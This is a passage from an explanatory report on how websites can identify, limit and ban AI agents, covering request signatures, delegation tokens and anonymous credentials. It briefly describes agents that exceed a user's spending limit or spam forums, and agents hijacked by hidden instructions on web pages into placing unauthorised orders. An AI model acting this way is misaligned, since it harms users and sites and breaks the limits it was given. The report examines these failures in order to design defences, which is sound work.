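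The wait depends on how long sites may keep the old copy. The draft's sample directory sets this limit at 24 hours (86,400 seconds). If a shop fetches the directory at 9:00 on Monday and the service removes the stolen key at 9:01, the shop could still accept the key until 9:00 on Tuesday, another 23 hours and 59 minutes. A shop that last fetched the directory at 10:00 on Sunday would drop the key after 59 minutes. If sites' fetches are spread evenly over the day, the stolen key will work for another 12 hours on average.

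The wait can exceed a day if the directory is unreachable when a site tries to refresh its copy. Under the draft, a site must not discard the keys it has because a fetch failed. Otherwise, every site that tried to refresh during an outage would become unable to verify the service's requests. But a thief who can knock the directory offline may be able to keep using the stolen key, perhaps until the validity date that came with it.

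Meunier and Major say that short signature lifetimes are the only way to act faster. Short lifetimes help against copied signatures but do little against a stolen key, because the thief can keep signing new requests. A service can prepare for theft by letting sites cache its key directory for only an hour, though sites must then fetch it more often. A site that learns of the theft can also refuse the key immediately, but the protocol gives the service no way to warn it.

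### Who signs and who checks

By late 2026 several of the largest companies were signing some of their traffic. OpenAI signs requests from ChatGPT agent and ChatGPT Work's cloud browser, but in its documentation it still tells sites to recognise its search crawler by name and IP address.

On 4 May 2026, Google published instructions for checking its signatures. Its signing is experimental and covers only some of Google-Agent's requests, under the address https://agent.bot.goog, so a site that refused every unsigned request claiming to come from Google-Agent would turn away genuine ones. Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* advises sites to keep using IP addresses, DNS lookups and user-agent strings as well.

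AWS introduced signing for AgentCore Browser as a preview in October 2025, and customers choose whether to turn it on. Meta, the most recent adopter, began signing some requests from its Muse agent and a web indexer around 12 October 2026 without announcing it. DataDome noticed the change, and Rijo (2026) reported it in *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test*. Few of Meta's requests were signed by the end of that month.

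Most site owners will never check a signature themselves, because their intermediary does it for them. Cloudflare checks signatures from crawlers and other bots that a company runs for itself, and from agents that users direct, which Cloudflare's *The age of agents* calls "signed agents". The service must first register its key directory with Cloudflare, although the draft itself requires no registration. AWS's firewall has checked signatures since November 2025. AWS (2025) announced that it would let verified AI agents through by default, where it had previously blocked unverified AI bots. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Browser now reduces CAPTCHAs with Web Bot Auth (Preview)* (2025) lists Akamai, Cloudflare and HUMAN Security as companies that recognise AgentCore's signatures.

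These announcements show that a few intermediaries can check signatures for a very large number of sites. There seems to be no independent measurement of how much agent traffic is signed. Google and Meta have joined OpenAI in signing requests since the AI Agent Index made its count, but both sign only some of the requests they send. Intermediaries' support for signatures is probably well ahead of agents' use of them.

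### What a site can do to a signed agent

A site can log, slow down or block a Signature-Agent address in the same way as an IP address. The signed address is the better target for a sanction because it stays the same when the agent moves to another network, and blocking it doesn't affect households that share an IP address with the agent. A block on the signed address also still works if the operator changes keys. Under the draft, sites ignore anything after a question mark in the address, so an operator can't create many identities from one directory by varying the ending.

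However, a blocked operator can register another domain, generate new keys and return under a new identity. Meunier and Major do not try to prevent this, and write that the protocol "targets honest clients that want to be recognised across requests". The harm a block does therefore depends on the value of the old domain. OpenAI would lose a great deal by abandoning chatgpt.com, which sites and intermediaries already recognise and let through, while the operator of an unknown scraper would lose only the price of a domain name.

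It is even easier for an operator whose signed agent is blocked to turn signing off and try again. In AgentCore Browser, signing is a single on-off setting, according to AWS's *BrowserSigningConfigInput*. The shop might still recognise the browser by its user-agent string, which names AgentCore in DataDome's sample, unless the operator changed that too.

The shop can't solve this by refusing all unsigned requests, because its human customers don't sign theirs either. Meunier and Major insist that an unsigned request is not evidence that the visitor is a machine, a person or somebody trying to avoid detection. The charter also rules out work on distinguishing people from bots that don't take part. A site that wants to find unsigned agents needs other methods.

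Web Bot Auth is therefore much better suited to withdrawing a privilege than to keeping anyone out. At the Montréal meeting, Martin Thomson described the group's problem as one of reputation and of offering bots a higher level of service. AWS promotes signing to its customers as a way to face fewer CAPTCHAs. An agent that loses such treatment can't regain it straight away by moving to a new domain. But the loss only matters if unsigned agents get worse service. If an agent that imitates Chrome gets the same pages just as quickly, its operator has little reason to sign and little to fear from losing a signed identity.

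Google suggests that, to respond faster, a site can send the page first, check the signature afterwards and apply any penalty to the caller's later requests. This is reasonable for a news article, but a shop should check the signature before it accepts an order, since a penalty on later requests won't undo a purchase.

Blocking https://chatgpt.com puts pressure on OpenAI, which can change how its agent behaves, but it also shuts out every customer who uses the agent. The signature doesn't identify which user is causing trouble, so Cloudflare supports a scrambled user number for that purpose. The draft also gives sites no way to share their opinion of an agent, so OpenAI may not notice a single shop's block unless an intermediary applies it across many sites. Rijo reports that a new coalition, whose members remain unnamed, is taking agent identity to the IETF.

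## Can a credential name the person or company behind an agent?

A shop can tell from a chatgpt.com signature that OpenAI's service sent a request, but not which agent made it or who wanted the purchase. Several groups have proposed credentials that would provide this information. A credential is a signed statement about an agent that others can check, such as "this agent works for Maria and may spend 200 dollars".

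### An identifier for each running agent

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving an identifier to every agent instance, a single running copy with its own task and memory. One chat session with ChatGPT is roughly one instance. Two instances of the same product can behave very differently if their users give them different instructions or an attacker hijacks one.

The identifier would combine a code for the system with a code for the instance, and the operator would send it with each request the agent makes. Neither code reveals anything about the user. The identifier is useful because it links the agent to other information, as a serial number links a product to its repair history. Chan and colleagues suggest first linking it to a description of the system, a list of the system's past incidents, and the identifiers of any agents that created this agent or were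 created by it.

They imagine an agent that recommends products, malfunctions and starts spamming forums. Each forum can cancel the agent's access key or block its IP address, but the agent can carry on at the next forum. If the agent had an identifier, every forum would report the same identifier to the operator, which could shut down that agent and tell its user. This is much more precise than blocking everything signed by chatgpt.com, but it works only if the operator responds to complaints.

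In another of their scenarios, a user's agent creates several more agents through different companies, and these agents make scam phone calls. The phone company stores each caller's identifier, and the police follow the links back to the first agent and its user. Chan and colleagues claim only a modest benefit, because the police could probably trace IP addresses instead, and identifiers might only save time. The scammer could also choose operators that don't issue identifiers, or break the link between two agents by copying text from one session into another by hand.

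An agent's user needs a reason to accept an identifier. Platforms could limit how fast unidentified visitors may act, and governments could require banks to ask for identifiers when agents make large transfers. Chan and colleagues compare this with encrypted web connections, which became normal partly because browsers warned people about sites without them. In their 2025 paper, they add that customers on gig-work platforms may be more willing to hire an agent if they know a person is accountable for it. But an identifier is useful only if other parties recognise it, so the first adopters gain little. In their 2024 paper, they recommend limited experiments, mainly where agents move money or contact people, and would still let agents without identifiers use services.

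### Delegation in three tokens

An identifier doesn't show that anyone gave the agent permission to act. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) extends two widely used protocols to prove that permission. OAuth 2.0 lets a person give one service limited access to another, such as letting a calendar read an airline itinerary. OpenID Connect adds proof of who the person is, and buttons such as "Log in with Google" use it. The company that vouches for the person, here Google, is the OpenID provider.

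Suppose Maria wants an agent to buy kitchen equipment, spending up to 200 dollars at one shop by Friday evening. Under South and colleagues' design, this would work as follows:

1. Maria logs in with her OpenID provider, which issues a signed token that identifies her. She would get the same token in any ordinary login.
2. She registers the agent with the provider, or the agent's vendor does it for her in the background. The agent receives a token with its own identifier and perhaps a description of what it can do.
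3. Maria signs a third token, the delegation, which sets out what the agent may do and until when. It contains a hash of each of the other two tokens, a short code that would change if the token changed, so nobody can attach her permission to a different agent.
4. The agent presents its credentials to the shop. The shop checks the signatures, the hashes and the expiry time, makes sure Maria hasn't cancelled the delegation, and compares the order with her limits.

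In simplified form, the delegation might contain:

```
user:     [hash of Maria's token]
agent:    [hash of the agent's token]
may do:   buy at shop.example
limit:    200 US dollars in total
expires:  Friday, 18:00
status:   https://id.example/status/8812
signed:   Maria
```

Maria would probably type her wishes in ordinary language. South and colleagues suggest that a model turn them into precise rules for her to review. They advise against relying on the agent's prompt alone to enforce the limit, because the agent might misread the prompt or a malicious page might override it, whereas ordinary software can enforce a numerical limit reliably. The review can also fail, because Maria might miss a mistake in the translation, and people who face constant requests for approval tend to grant them without reading.

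### When the agent overspends

On Tuesday the agent buys a kettle for 140 dollars, and on Wednesday it buys a coffee grinder for 90. Neither order exceeds the 200-dollar limit, so a shop that checks each order separately will accept both, for a total of 230 dollars. To prevent this, the shop has to keep a running total for each delegation. It would then refuse the grinder, because only 60 dollars remain.

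If the shop kept no total, it can still trace the breach afterwards. Its log shows that both orders came with the same delegation and together went 30 dollars over the limit. Maria's signature shows that she agreed to 200 dollars. The shop can identify the instance from the agent's token and trace Maria's own token to her through the OpenID provider. It can then refuse further orders under that delegation, ask Maria to cancel it and report the instance to its operator.

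None of this explains why the agent overspent. It may have lost track of the kettle, a web page may have misled it, or Maria may have told it in the chat to go ahead. To find out, the shop would need the agent's logs, which the operator or Maria has.

The tokens are also evidence against the shop, because they showed it the limit and it sold the grinder anyway. South and colleagues explain that under the law of agency, people can be bound by what their representative does if an outsider reasonably believed that the representative had permission. A shop holding a delegation for 200 dollars would struggle to show that it reasonably believed the agent could spend 230. They also point to the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which 49 US states have adopted. Under the act, if two parties agree on a security procedure and one of them skips it, the other may be able to avoid the consequences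 of an error that the procedure would have caught. Maria might therefore be able to return the grinder, although how courts will apply these rules to AI agents is uncertain.

### Other ways to issue the credential

South and colleagues' proposal is one of several that build on OAuth. An ordinary OAuth token may identify only an application, and one application can run many agents. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) would name both the user and the agent in the token, in separate fields called "sub" (subject) and "act" (actor). If Maria's agent hands the job to a second agent, a new token names the second agent as the actor, with the first nested inside that field, and keeps Maria as the subject. A shop could then read the whole chain. McGuinness leaves each service to decide which agents may act for which users.

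None of these OAuth extensions is a finished standard. *OAuth 2.0 Extension* (Dissanayaka and Senarath, 2025) proposed that a service name the particular agent when it asks for the user's consent, but the draft expired in February 2026. McGuinness's April draft was due to expire on 1 November. In July, *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (2026) proposed combining several OAuth extensions, including those for evidence of the user's consent and for delegation through more than one agent.

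Other designs do without a central login provider. An agent's owner creates a decentralised identifier (DID) from a public key, and the DID leads to a document that lists the owner's keys. By itself, a DID proves only that the same key holder has returned. Names and permissions come from verifiable credentials, which are claims signed by an issuer such as an employer or auditor. The agent keeps them and shows them to a shop, which checks the issuer's signature. A shared registry, often a blockchain, stores the identifiers and records which credentials the issuers have withdrawn. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) argues that this suits agents better than central registration, because people can copy and retire agents at machine speed across platforms that don't trust one another.

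South and colleagues see advantages in both OpenID Connect and verifiable credentials. An OpenID provider can see where an agent logs in, while verifiable credentials can let the agent disclose less about its user. But OpenID Connect has well-tested tools for renewing and cancelling tokens, which a system of verifiable credentials would have to rebuild. They expect a mixture of the two to be most practical.

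*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025), first published as a draft in August 2025, is a proposed standard for registering agents on Ethereum, a public blockchain. People from MetaMask, the Ethereum Foundation, Google and Coinbase wrote it, according to a guide for software developers (Singh, 2026). The standard has three registries: one for identities, one for clients' feedback and one for independent checks of an agent's work.

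Anyone can register an agent. The owner calls a function on the blockchain, receives the next number in the sequence and links it to a file describing the agent. Nobody checks the owner's name. In the first draft, De Rossi and colleagues left it to users to verify that an agent belonged to the web domain it listed. A later version published by Ethereum made each registration a tradable token, so an owner could sell an agent's identity along with its reputation.

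That version allowed clients to score an agent from 0 to 100, but only with an authorisation that the agent's side had signed, normally when it accepted a task. A company that hired the agent could therefore complain, but not a forum that the agent had spammed, because the forum had never given it a task. An owner could also invent clients to raise the agent's score.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) covers only purchases, and its credentials are called mandates. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines a Checkout Mandate for what the agent is buying and a linked Payment Mandate for the money. The payments company Eco says that when the user is present, the agent sends the signed Payment Mandate to a credential provider, which checks it and releases a means of payment. The shop confirms that the checkout matches the one it created. The shop and its payment processor then issue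 receipts.

If Maria will be away, she can sign "open" mandates in advance, which contain limits instead of a finished order. Eco lists a budget, permitted payees and a range of dates among the possible limits, so her instructions would fit almost exactly. The total spent still has to be tracked carefully, because if the agent submits the kettle and the grinder at the same moment, two checks could each show the full 200 dollars unspent. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes an addition to AP2 that makes an authorisation usable only once, and proposes a separate protocol that sets aside part of the budget before approving an order.

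| Design | Who issues the credential | Whom it names | Who can cancel it | Who pays if someone misuses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OAuth extensions | A login provider; in South and colleagues' version, the user signs the delegation | The user's account and the agent | The user or the provider | Contracts and general law decide |
| DIDs with verifiable credentials | The owner creates the identifier; an employer, auditor or other issuer signs the claims | Whomever the issuer vouches for, possibly nobody | The issuer can withdraw its claims, but the owner keeps the identifier | Usually undecided; Ramil and colleagues propose that owners pledge collateral |
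| ERC-8004 | The owner registers the agent | The owner's blockchain address | The 2025 texts give platforms no way to cancel a registration | Outside the standard |
| AP2 mandates | The user signs them | The user, to the companies handling the payment | It ends on any date the user set; the credential provider can refuse payment sooner | Payment networks decide, with mandates and receipts as evidence |

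AP2 comes closest to settling who bears a loss, because payment networks already have dispute procedures. But AP2 itself is only meant to provide evidence that helps those networks establish liability. The networks could still disagree with Maria about whether a coffee grinder counts as kitchen equipment.

### Can the credential lead to the wrong party?

A shop can find every signature valid and still end up with the wrong name, or with no name at all.

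An agent is software, so anyone who copies it along with its private key has a second agent that signs as the first does. Otsuka and colleagues conclude that nobody can guarantee an instance is unique without tying it to particular hardware. If Maria made the copies herself, the shop may not mind, because both lead back to her and draw on the same allowance. But a site that wants to stop one misbehaving copy can't tell it from the others. An operator can also build a good reputation with one model and then secretly replace it with a malicious one under the same DID. Ramil and colleagues propose recording a fingerprint of the model and continually comparing it with the agent's behaviour. That would be difficult, because even an unaltered model's behaviour varies.

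Otsuka and colleagues report that 21.9% of organisations give their agents separate identities, while 45.6% run agents on shared access keys. If ten agents use one key, a platform can't tell from its log of that key which of them placed an order, however good the protocol is.

Delegation becomes harder to follow when one agent passes work to another. OAuth handles a single handover well, but Otsuka and colleagues found no deployed standard for verifying a longer chain. *InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes that each link may narrow the permissions but never widen them. An agent allowed to spend 200 dollars could let a second agent spend 50 dollars, but not 300. A shop could check this limit from the signed credentials without trusting either agent.

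This works only if the second agent presents the chain. It could instead log in to an ordinary account, send Chrome's user-agent string and pay with a saved card, and it would look like a normal customer to the shop. A shop could require a full chain from every agent, but it would first have to recognise which of its customers were agents.

Identifiers that people issue to themselves have a more basic weakness, because a DID is as easy to replace as a key pair. Even the user's token in South and colleagues' design might lead only to an email account, since they accept that as one way to link a delegation to a person. Designers address this by having someone else vouch for the agent. Zou and colleagues propose an identity card with separately signed entries for the agent's developer, code, operator and deployment, so that a platform could direct its complaint to whichever party can fix the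 problem.

The platform then has to trust whoever signed those entries. In their 2025 paper, Chan and colleagues give the example of TrustARC, a company that certified websites' privacy practices but often skipped the checks. They cite evidence that websites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than those without. Dishonest operators could likewise be the most eager to buy agent certificates from a lenient issuer.

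Theft causes the opposite problem, because the credential then names a real person who did nothing wrong. If someone steals the agent's key and Maria's delegation, the shop's records will point to her. Chan and colleagues (2024) warn that people falsely accused in this way may lack the money or expertise to expose the flaw. They say that investigators shouldn't treat an identifier as conclusive, and that everyone who can see a compromised identifier should be able to find out that it is compromised. Short expiry times also help, and Maria can cancel her delegation once she notices the theft.

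A hijacked agent is harder to deal with because nobody has stolen its tokens. A web page with hidden instructions could make Maria's agent use her genuine tokens to order goods for a stranger. South and colleagues argue that precise limits at least contain the damage. With such limits, the agent could waste 200 dollars at one shop but couldn't empty her bank account. In their 2025 paper, Chan and colleagues also consider having an auditor certify that an attacker had manipulated an agent. That certification could be grounds for reversing what the agent did.

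Zou and colleagues want an agent to sign a record of every action with a protected key, so that nobody can later deny what the agent did. This would help against an operator who lies about a transfer. But it would also make it harder for someone whose agent was hijacked to convince a shop that the purchase wasn't hers. Deciding fairly who pays requires evidence of what she wanted and what the agent read, as well as the signed record of what it did.

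### What governments and standards bodies have asked for

In May 2026, researchers, AI companies and government bodies met in Singapore to agree on priorities for AI safety research. The resulting 2026 Singapore Consensus has a companion report on AI agents, which lists "traceable identity" as the second of its ten principles. This principle calls for each agent to have a unique, verifiable identifier, with credentials that grant specific permissions, expire, and that the agent cannot pass on. Other parties should be able to verify the agent, trace its actions back to it and intervene if it malfunctions.

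The companion report divides the work among several parties. Model vendors should provide checkable information about their models and announce significant changes. Agent developers should build the systems that issue credentials, and operators should keep those credentials up to date. Cloud companies should tie credentials to the environment in which an agent runs, so that a thief can't use them elsewhere, as Google Cloud already does in one of its products. The companion report also raises the question of whether an agent's credentials should expire, transfer or need fresh approval when the agent outlives the session in which the user authorised it. The question doesn't arise in Maria's case because her delegation ends on Friday.

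The principle isn't binding, and it doesn't specify which of the competing designs to use. Some governments are considering more centralised systems. According to the companion report, guidance from the Cyberspace Administration of China calls for a national platform where people can look up an agent's developer, declared capabilities and compliance certificates. The platform would resemble the vehicle registries that Chan and colleagues use as an analogy, but it would cover only agents whose operators registered them.

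In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an early stage of its work on agent identity. Its cybersecurity centre has published a concept paper on identity and authorisation for agents, and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched a broader AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. When Otsuka and colleagues reviewed this work that April, the concept paper listed five focus areas but gave no instructions a company could follow. They also found no federal law on AI identity, and no country with a liability framework for autonomous agents. A shop that traces an overspend to Maria's agent would therefore have to rely on its contracts, the payment network's rules and general law to decide who should cover the 30 dollars.

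## Can a site ban an agent without learning whose it is?

A shop that can trace an agent's overspending to its user can also record everything else the agent looks at there. If the agent shows the same credential to a newspaper and a health forum, the three sites can combine their records. But a site can only ban someone permanently if it can recognise them when they return, so a lasting ban seems to require the kind of identity that makes tracking possible.

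Visitors who use a VPN or block tracking already face more CAPTCHAs, registration walls and refusals, because they look more like bots to a site (Mozilla, 2026). Sites that can't tell a customer's agent from an abusive one often block both. Web Bot Auth doesn't help sites tell them apart, because it identifies only the company behind an agent. Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) argues against extending it to individual users because of the risk to their privacy.

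The alternative is an anonymous credential, which proves something about its holder, such as having an account in good standing, without revealing who the holder is. The cryptographer David Chaum described such credentials in 1985.

### A token signed blind

Privacy Pass is the best-established system of this kind. Its developers designed it in 2018 to spare users of Tor, a network that hides their IP addresses, from solving the same CAPTCHAs over and over. It involves an issuer that knows the user and a site that doesn't:

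1. Maria logs in with the issuer, which checks that she hasn't used up her allowance of tokens.
2. Her software picks a long random serial number and disguises, or "blinds", it with a second random number. It sends the issuer only the disguised number.
3. The issuer signs the disguised number with its private key.
4. Maria's software removes the disguise, which leaves a valid signature on the original serial number. The serial number and the signature together make up the token.
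5. Her agent gives the token to a forum. The forum checks the signature with the issuer's public key and makes sure that nobody has spent that serial number before.

An example with small numbers shows how step 4 is possible. Suppose the issuer signs a number by raising it to the seventh power and keeping the remainder after division by 33. The forum checks a signature by cubing it and again keeping the remainder after division by 33. Each operation undoes the other. Maria's serial number is 5 and her blinding number is 2. Her software cubes 2 to get 8, multiplies by 5 to get 40, and sends the issuer the remainder, 7. The issuer raises 7 to the seventh power and returns the remainder, 28. Her software divides 28 by 2 to get the signature, 14. The forum cubes 14 to get 2,744, which leaves a remainder of 5, the serial number.

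The issuer has seen only 7 and 28. A serial number of 8 with a blinding number of 14 would also have produced 7, so the issuer can't tell which token it signed, even if the forum shares every token it receives. Real keys have more than 600 digits, and the software scrambles the serial number before blinding it, but the principle is the same.

### Ten tokens a day

Suppose the issuer gives each account ten tokens a day and the forum requires one token per post. Maria's agent can post ten times a day. An operator with a thousand agents and one account also gets ten posts a day, so each agent can post once every hundred days on average. For every agent to post ten times a day, the operator needs 10,000 tokens a day, which requires a thousand accounts. If each account requires a subscription at five dollars a month, the accounts will cost 5,000 dollars a month. If each requires only an email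 address, they will cost very little and the limit will hardly matter.

The forum can use these tokens to limit volume but not to ban anyone. If the third post is spam, the forum can delete it, but the account's remaining seven tokens still work because the forum can't tell which ones they are. Cloudflare counts this among the main weaknesses of Privacy Pass for controlling agents. Another is that one allowance has to cover every site, so an honest user who visits many sites may run out of tokens.

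Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials (ARC), which the IETF's Privacy Pass group is developing, solve the second problem. The issuer grants one credential, and the user's software uses it to derive a fixed number of single-use tokens that nobody can link to one another. According to Cloudflare, the limit can apply separately at each site. This is convenient for Maria but also lets spammers post more, because an operator limited to ten posts a day at each forum could make 5,000 a day across 500 forums. A forum using ARC cannot stop a particular holder before the allowance is used up.

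A site can ban an agent without learning whose it is by using Anonymous Credit Tokens (ACT). *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Credit Tokens* (Schlesinger and Meunier, 2026) describes a credential that holds a balance the site can't see. When an agent with ten credits spends one, the old credential stops working and the site sends back a "refund", which the agent's software turns into a new credential with nine. If the site objects to what the agent did, it can withhold the refund, which leaves the agent with nothing to spend. Copying the credential doesn't help, because the site accepts only the first copy it receives. According to a slide deck by Schlesinger, who works at Google, Google and Cloudflare are exploring ACT for limiting AI agents.

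The site has to decide quickly, though. If the forum returns the refund at once and a volunteer finds the spam the next morning, it is too late to withhold the refund, because the agent already holds a new credential that the forum can't connect to the post. The forum could delay every refund until somebody has read the post, but honest agents would have to wait too. An honest agent can also lose its credential if the connection fails before the refund arrives, unless the site keeps a record and sends the refund again.

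### What PACT would add

Private Access Control Tokens (PACT) would extend this approach to the whole web, so that a site could rely on what other sites know about a visitor. Dennis Jackson of Mozilla had posted a proposal by December 2025. That month, a Google employee put it on the agenda of an anti-fraud group at the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets standards for browsers (Trouton, 2025). Cloudflare announced the project on 22 June 2026 together with Mozilla, Google, Microsoft and Shopify.

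As Mozilla describes it, any site that knows something about a user that would be hard to fake at scale can become an "Anchor". A VPN company, for example, knows who pays for a subscription. The Anchor gives the user's browser a few blindly signed tokens called Endorsements. When the user arrives at an unfamiliar site, the browser exchanges one for a Credential with a balance that can go up or down, much like ACT's. The "Moderator" issues and updates the Credential. It is usually the site itself but can be a company that serves many sites. Each Moderator chooses which Anchors to accept. It learns that an Endorsement came from one of them but not which one, because even knowing which service a visitor subscribes to would reveal something about the visitor.

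Cloudflare and Mozilla make different claims about what this proves. Cloudflare's announcement mentions sites with strong knowledge of "personhood" and says the tokens will prove that "a human is in the loop". Mozilla claims only that the visitor holds something scarce and is within the site's rate limit. Mozilla's description fits the design better, because one person can buy two VPN subscriptions. Mozilla would also let an agent's operator act as an Anchor and vouch for its own agents, with no check that a person is involved.

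An agent can also carry its user's Credential. In *Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements (MoLE) Architecture*, a technical draft that grew out of PACT, Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier (2026) point out that the site can't tell from the Credential whether Maria or her agent is visiting. If the agent breaks the rules, the site reduces the balance or withholds the new Credential, which penalizes Maria without the site learning her name. Like an account ban, the penalty falls on someone who can switch the agent off but can't fix a fault in the product. The draft also allows a separate pool of Anchors for agents. A site could then stop accepting an agent company's Endorsements, with much the same effect as blocking its signed address.

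How long Maria stays out depends on how easily she can get another Endorsement. Schlesinger and colleagues require that each Endorsement work only once with a given Moderator, so that a user can't keep exchanging it for a new balance, and they expect Anchors to ration Endorsements. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) adapts the design for bots and would let a bot reuse an Endorsement after a set period. If that period is 30 days and a forum cuts a bot off two days after it uses an Endorsement, the bot has to wait 28 days or find another one. Rescorla and Barnes warn that a bot can obtain several Endorsements if registration is cheap.

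A Moderator that covers many sites can make the penalty much heavier, because bad behaviour on one site reduces access to all of them. Good behaviour also improves access to all of them, which gives an operator a reason to look after an old Credential.

PACT was still a proposal in the summer of 2026. Individuals at Google, Mozilla and Cloudflare wrote the MoLE draft and its two companions, all dated 6 July, and no IETF working group had adopted them. The IETF has set up a mailing list for MoLE but labels it as not belonging to a working group. *Cloudflare's PACT Is Not Live Yet* (Manic, 2026) told site owners on 31 July that they could not use PACT yet. Mozilla says that many details still need work and that the whole system needs a thorough privacy and security analysis.

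### Banning someone for a visit that is already over

Two research systems from 2007 let a site act against an anonymous visitor after the visit. Both predate AI agents and were meant to help sites such as Wikipedia, which had blocked editing through Tor because of vandals, let other Tor users back in.

Johnson, Kapadia, Tsang and Smith described the first in *Nymble* (2007). It divides what is known about a user between two organisations. The user contacts one directly, so it sees the user's IP address and issues a pseudonym for it. The user then contacts the other through Tor, shows the pseudonym, names a site and receives a set of tickets for that site, one for each short period of the day (288 tickets if each period is five minutes). The site sees no connection between the tickets.

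If the user vandalises a page at noon, the site sends the noon ticket to the second organisation. The organisation returns a value that lets the site compute the user's remaining tickets for the day and refuse them. The site cannot compute earlier tickets, so the morning's visits stay unlinkable, and the user's IP address stays hidden from the site. At midnight everyone gets new tickets and the ban ends. The scheme's weak point is that users must trust the two organisations not to identify them by pooling what they know.

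*Blacklistable Anonymous Credentials* (2007), by Tsang, Au, Kapadia and Smith, describes a scheme called BLAC that works without the organisations that could unmask a user. Each user enrols once and receives a credential containing a secret number, *x*. On each visit, the user's software takes a new number, *b*, and makes a ticket consisting of *b* and *bˣ*, using a kind of arithmetic that makes it impractical to work out *x* from the ticket. To ban somebody, a site adds the ticket from the bad visit to its list, even if the visit was a month ago.

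On the next visit, the user's software has to give a zero-knowledge proof that none of the tickets on the list came from its own *x*. This kind of proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The site admits only users who can produce the proof, and it still doesn't know who a banned user is or which earlier visits were theirs. The drawback is that the software has to deal with every ticket on the list, so a forum with 10,000 bans would require 10,000 comparisons from each visitor.

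| System | What the forum can do about a spam post | When the agent can return |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy Pass tokens | Delete the post | Immediately, with its remaining tokens |
| ARC | Delete the post | Immediately, until it reaches its limit |
| PACT | Withhold the new Credential, if it notices in time | When it has another usable Endorsement |
| Nymble | Refuse the user's later tickets that day | The next day |
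| BLAC | Put the ticket on its list at any time | When the forum removes the ticket, or the user manages to enrol again |

ARC therefore only limits volume. PACT can also end a visitor's access, but unlike BLAC, it doesn't let the forum look back at an old post and exclude whoever wrote it. Rescorla and Barnes list deny lists among the things their system can't support and explain that controls that depend on knowing an abuser's identity don't work with anonymous authentication. That rules out a list of names, but BLAC shows that a site can still keep a list of bad visits if it accepts the extra computation.

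### One credential per person

BLAC's bans work only if users can't enrol twice, because a banned user who enrols again gets a new secret number and passes the check. Adler, Hitzig, Jain and colleagues propose a remedy in *Personhood credentials* (2024), in which an issuer would give each person at most one credential after checking something hard to duplicate, such as a government record or an iris scan.

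The person's software would use the credential's number to generate a separate pseudonym for each site, without showing the number to the sites. Maria would always have the same pseudonym at the forum and a different one at the shop, and neither the sites nor the issuer could link the two. If the forum banned her pseudonym, she couldn't generate another one for the forum from the same credential. The operator with a thousand agents would have one pseudonym at the forum for all of them, so one ban would block them all.

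Adler and colleagues also suggest that people could delegate their credential to an agent, which could then show that it acts for a real person without naming that person. But as with signed requests, a banned operator could return without a credential unless the forum required one from everyone.

This design allows a little tracking so that bans work much better. The forum can link all of Maria's visits to it, as it could if she had an ordinary account, whereas PACT is meant to prevent even that. People who already post under a username on the forum lose almost no privacy, but someone who reads a medical site without logging in would lose more.

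### Who controls access, and who is left without it

The blog rud.is (2026) criticizes PACT as a new "trust oligopoly" because a few large companies would decide whose visitors count as trustworthy. Mozilla rejects two earlier schemes over the same worry. Apple's Private Access Tokens depend on Apple's control over its devices, and Google's Web Environment Integrity, abandoned in 2023, would have let sites demand proof that a visitor was running approved software. PACT is meant to avoid this problem by letting any site become an Anchor and every Moderator choose its own Anchors.

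Because the Moderator can't see which Anchor vouched for a misbehaving visitor, it will struggle to judge a new Anchor. Mozilla concedes that sites may then accept only a few Anchors they consider safe. It proposes encrypted statistics that would give each Anchor an overall score without exposing any user, but the section on this feedback in the July draft was only a placeholder. Rescorla and Barnes also note that having few Anchors is simplest for bots, so bot operators may favour concentration too.

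Having more issuers would spread the power but weaken bans. If a forum accepts personhood credentials from five issuers, one person may be able to collect all five and return four times after being banned. Adler and colleagues still favour several issuers, because a handful of credentials per person is a tight limit on someone who wants thousands. That seems right for spam, but the limit is less help to a forum with one determined harasser.

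People can also sell or share their credentials. An operator who can't enrol a thousand times might pay a thousand people for theirs. The rud.is blogger predicts that such "token farming" will become a business and worries that the remedy will be to tie tokens to approved hardware, which would bring back what Google abandoned. ACT makes sharing awkward because two people can't spend the same credential at once, but it doesn't prevent an outright sale. Under a personhood scheme, sellers risk being banned from sites under the only credential they have. Adler and colleagues want issuers to discourage transfers further, for instance by requiring people to renew their credentials. These deterrents would raise the price of credentials without ending the trade, since somebody who never visits the forum loses nothing by being banned from it.

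The hardest objection concerns visitors who have no credential. rud.is lists Tor users, people with unusual browsers, security researchers and web archives among the legitimate visitors who may have no issuer to vouch for them. Some people may also lack government documents, and others may refuse an iris scan. Mozilla replies that a visitor without an Endorsement could still solve a CAPTCHA, create an account or log in through another service, so nobody would be worse off than today.

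But Mozilla also says that bots now solve CAPTCHAs faster and more reliably than people do. If solving one earns a new Credential, a banned agent can solve one and return within seconds. A site that stops issuing Credentials this way will have stronger bans, but it will also turn away the people this option was meant for. Sites could keep the option and give newcomers a very small balance that grows with good behaviour, which PACT's adjustable Credentials would allow. An operator with a thousand agents could still collect a thousand small balances, so the site would need some other way to detect that the same operator runs them all.

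## Can a platform recognise an agent that does not declare itself?

A site can try to recognise an undeclared agent by fingerprinting, which means identifying it from traits such as the fonts on its machine or the rhythm of its typing. Fingerprinting needs no cooperation from the agent, so it is the obvious method to try on a visitor that sends Chrome's user-agent string but no signature or credential. Researchers published several tests of it in 2026, some with perfect scores, but they tested on small artificial sites. A shop that relied on those scores to ban agents would probably ban many of its own customers.

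### From the first request to the last click

A site can start timing a visitor's requests from the first one, but it needs several to see a pattern. *Whose Agent Are You?* compares six agents. ChatGPT's agent sent requests in short bursts with long pauses, Gemini's worked slowly at even intervals, and Claude's was fast and kept much the same pace on every run. The timing depends on how each product alternates between consulting its model and acting, and it may change with the task or the website.

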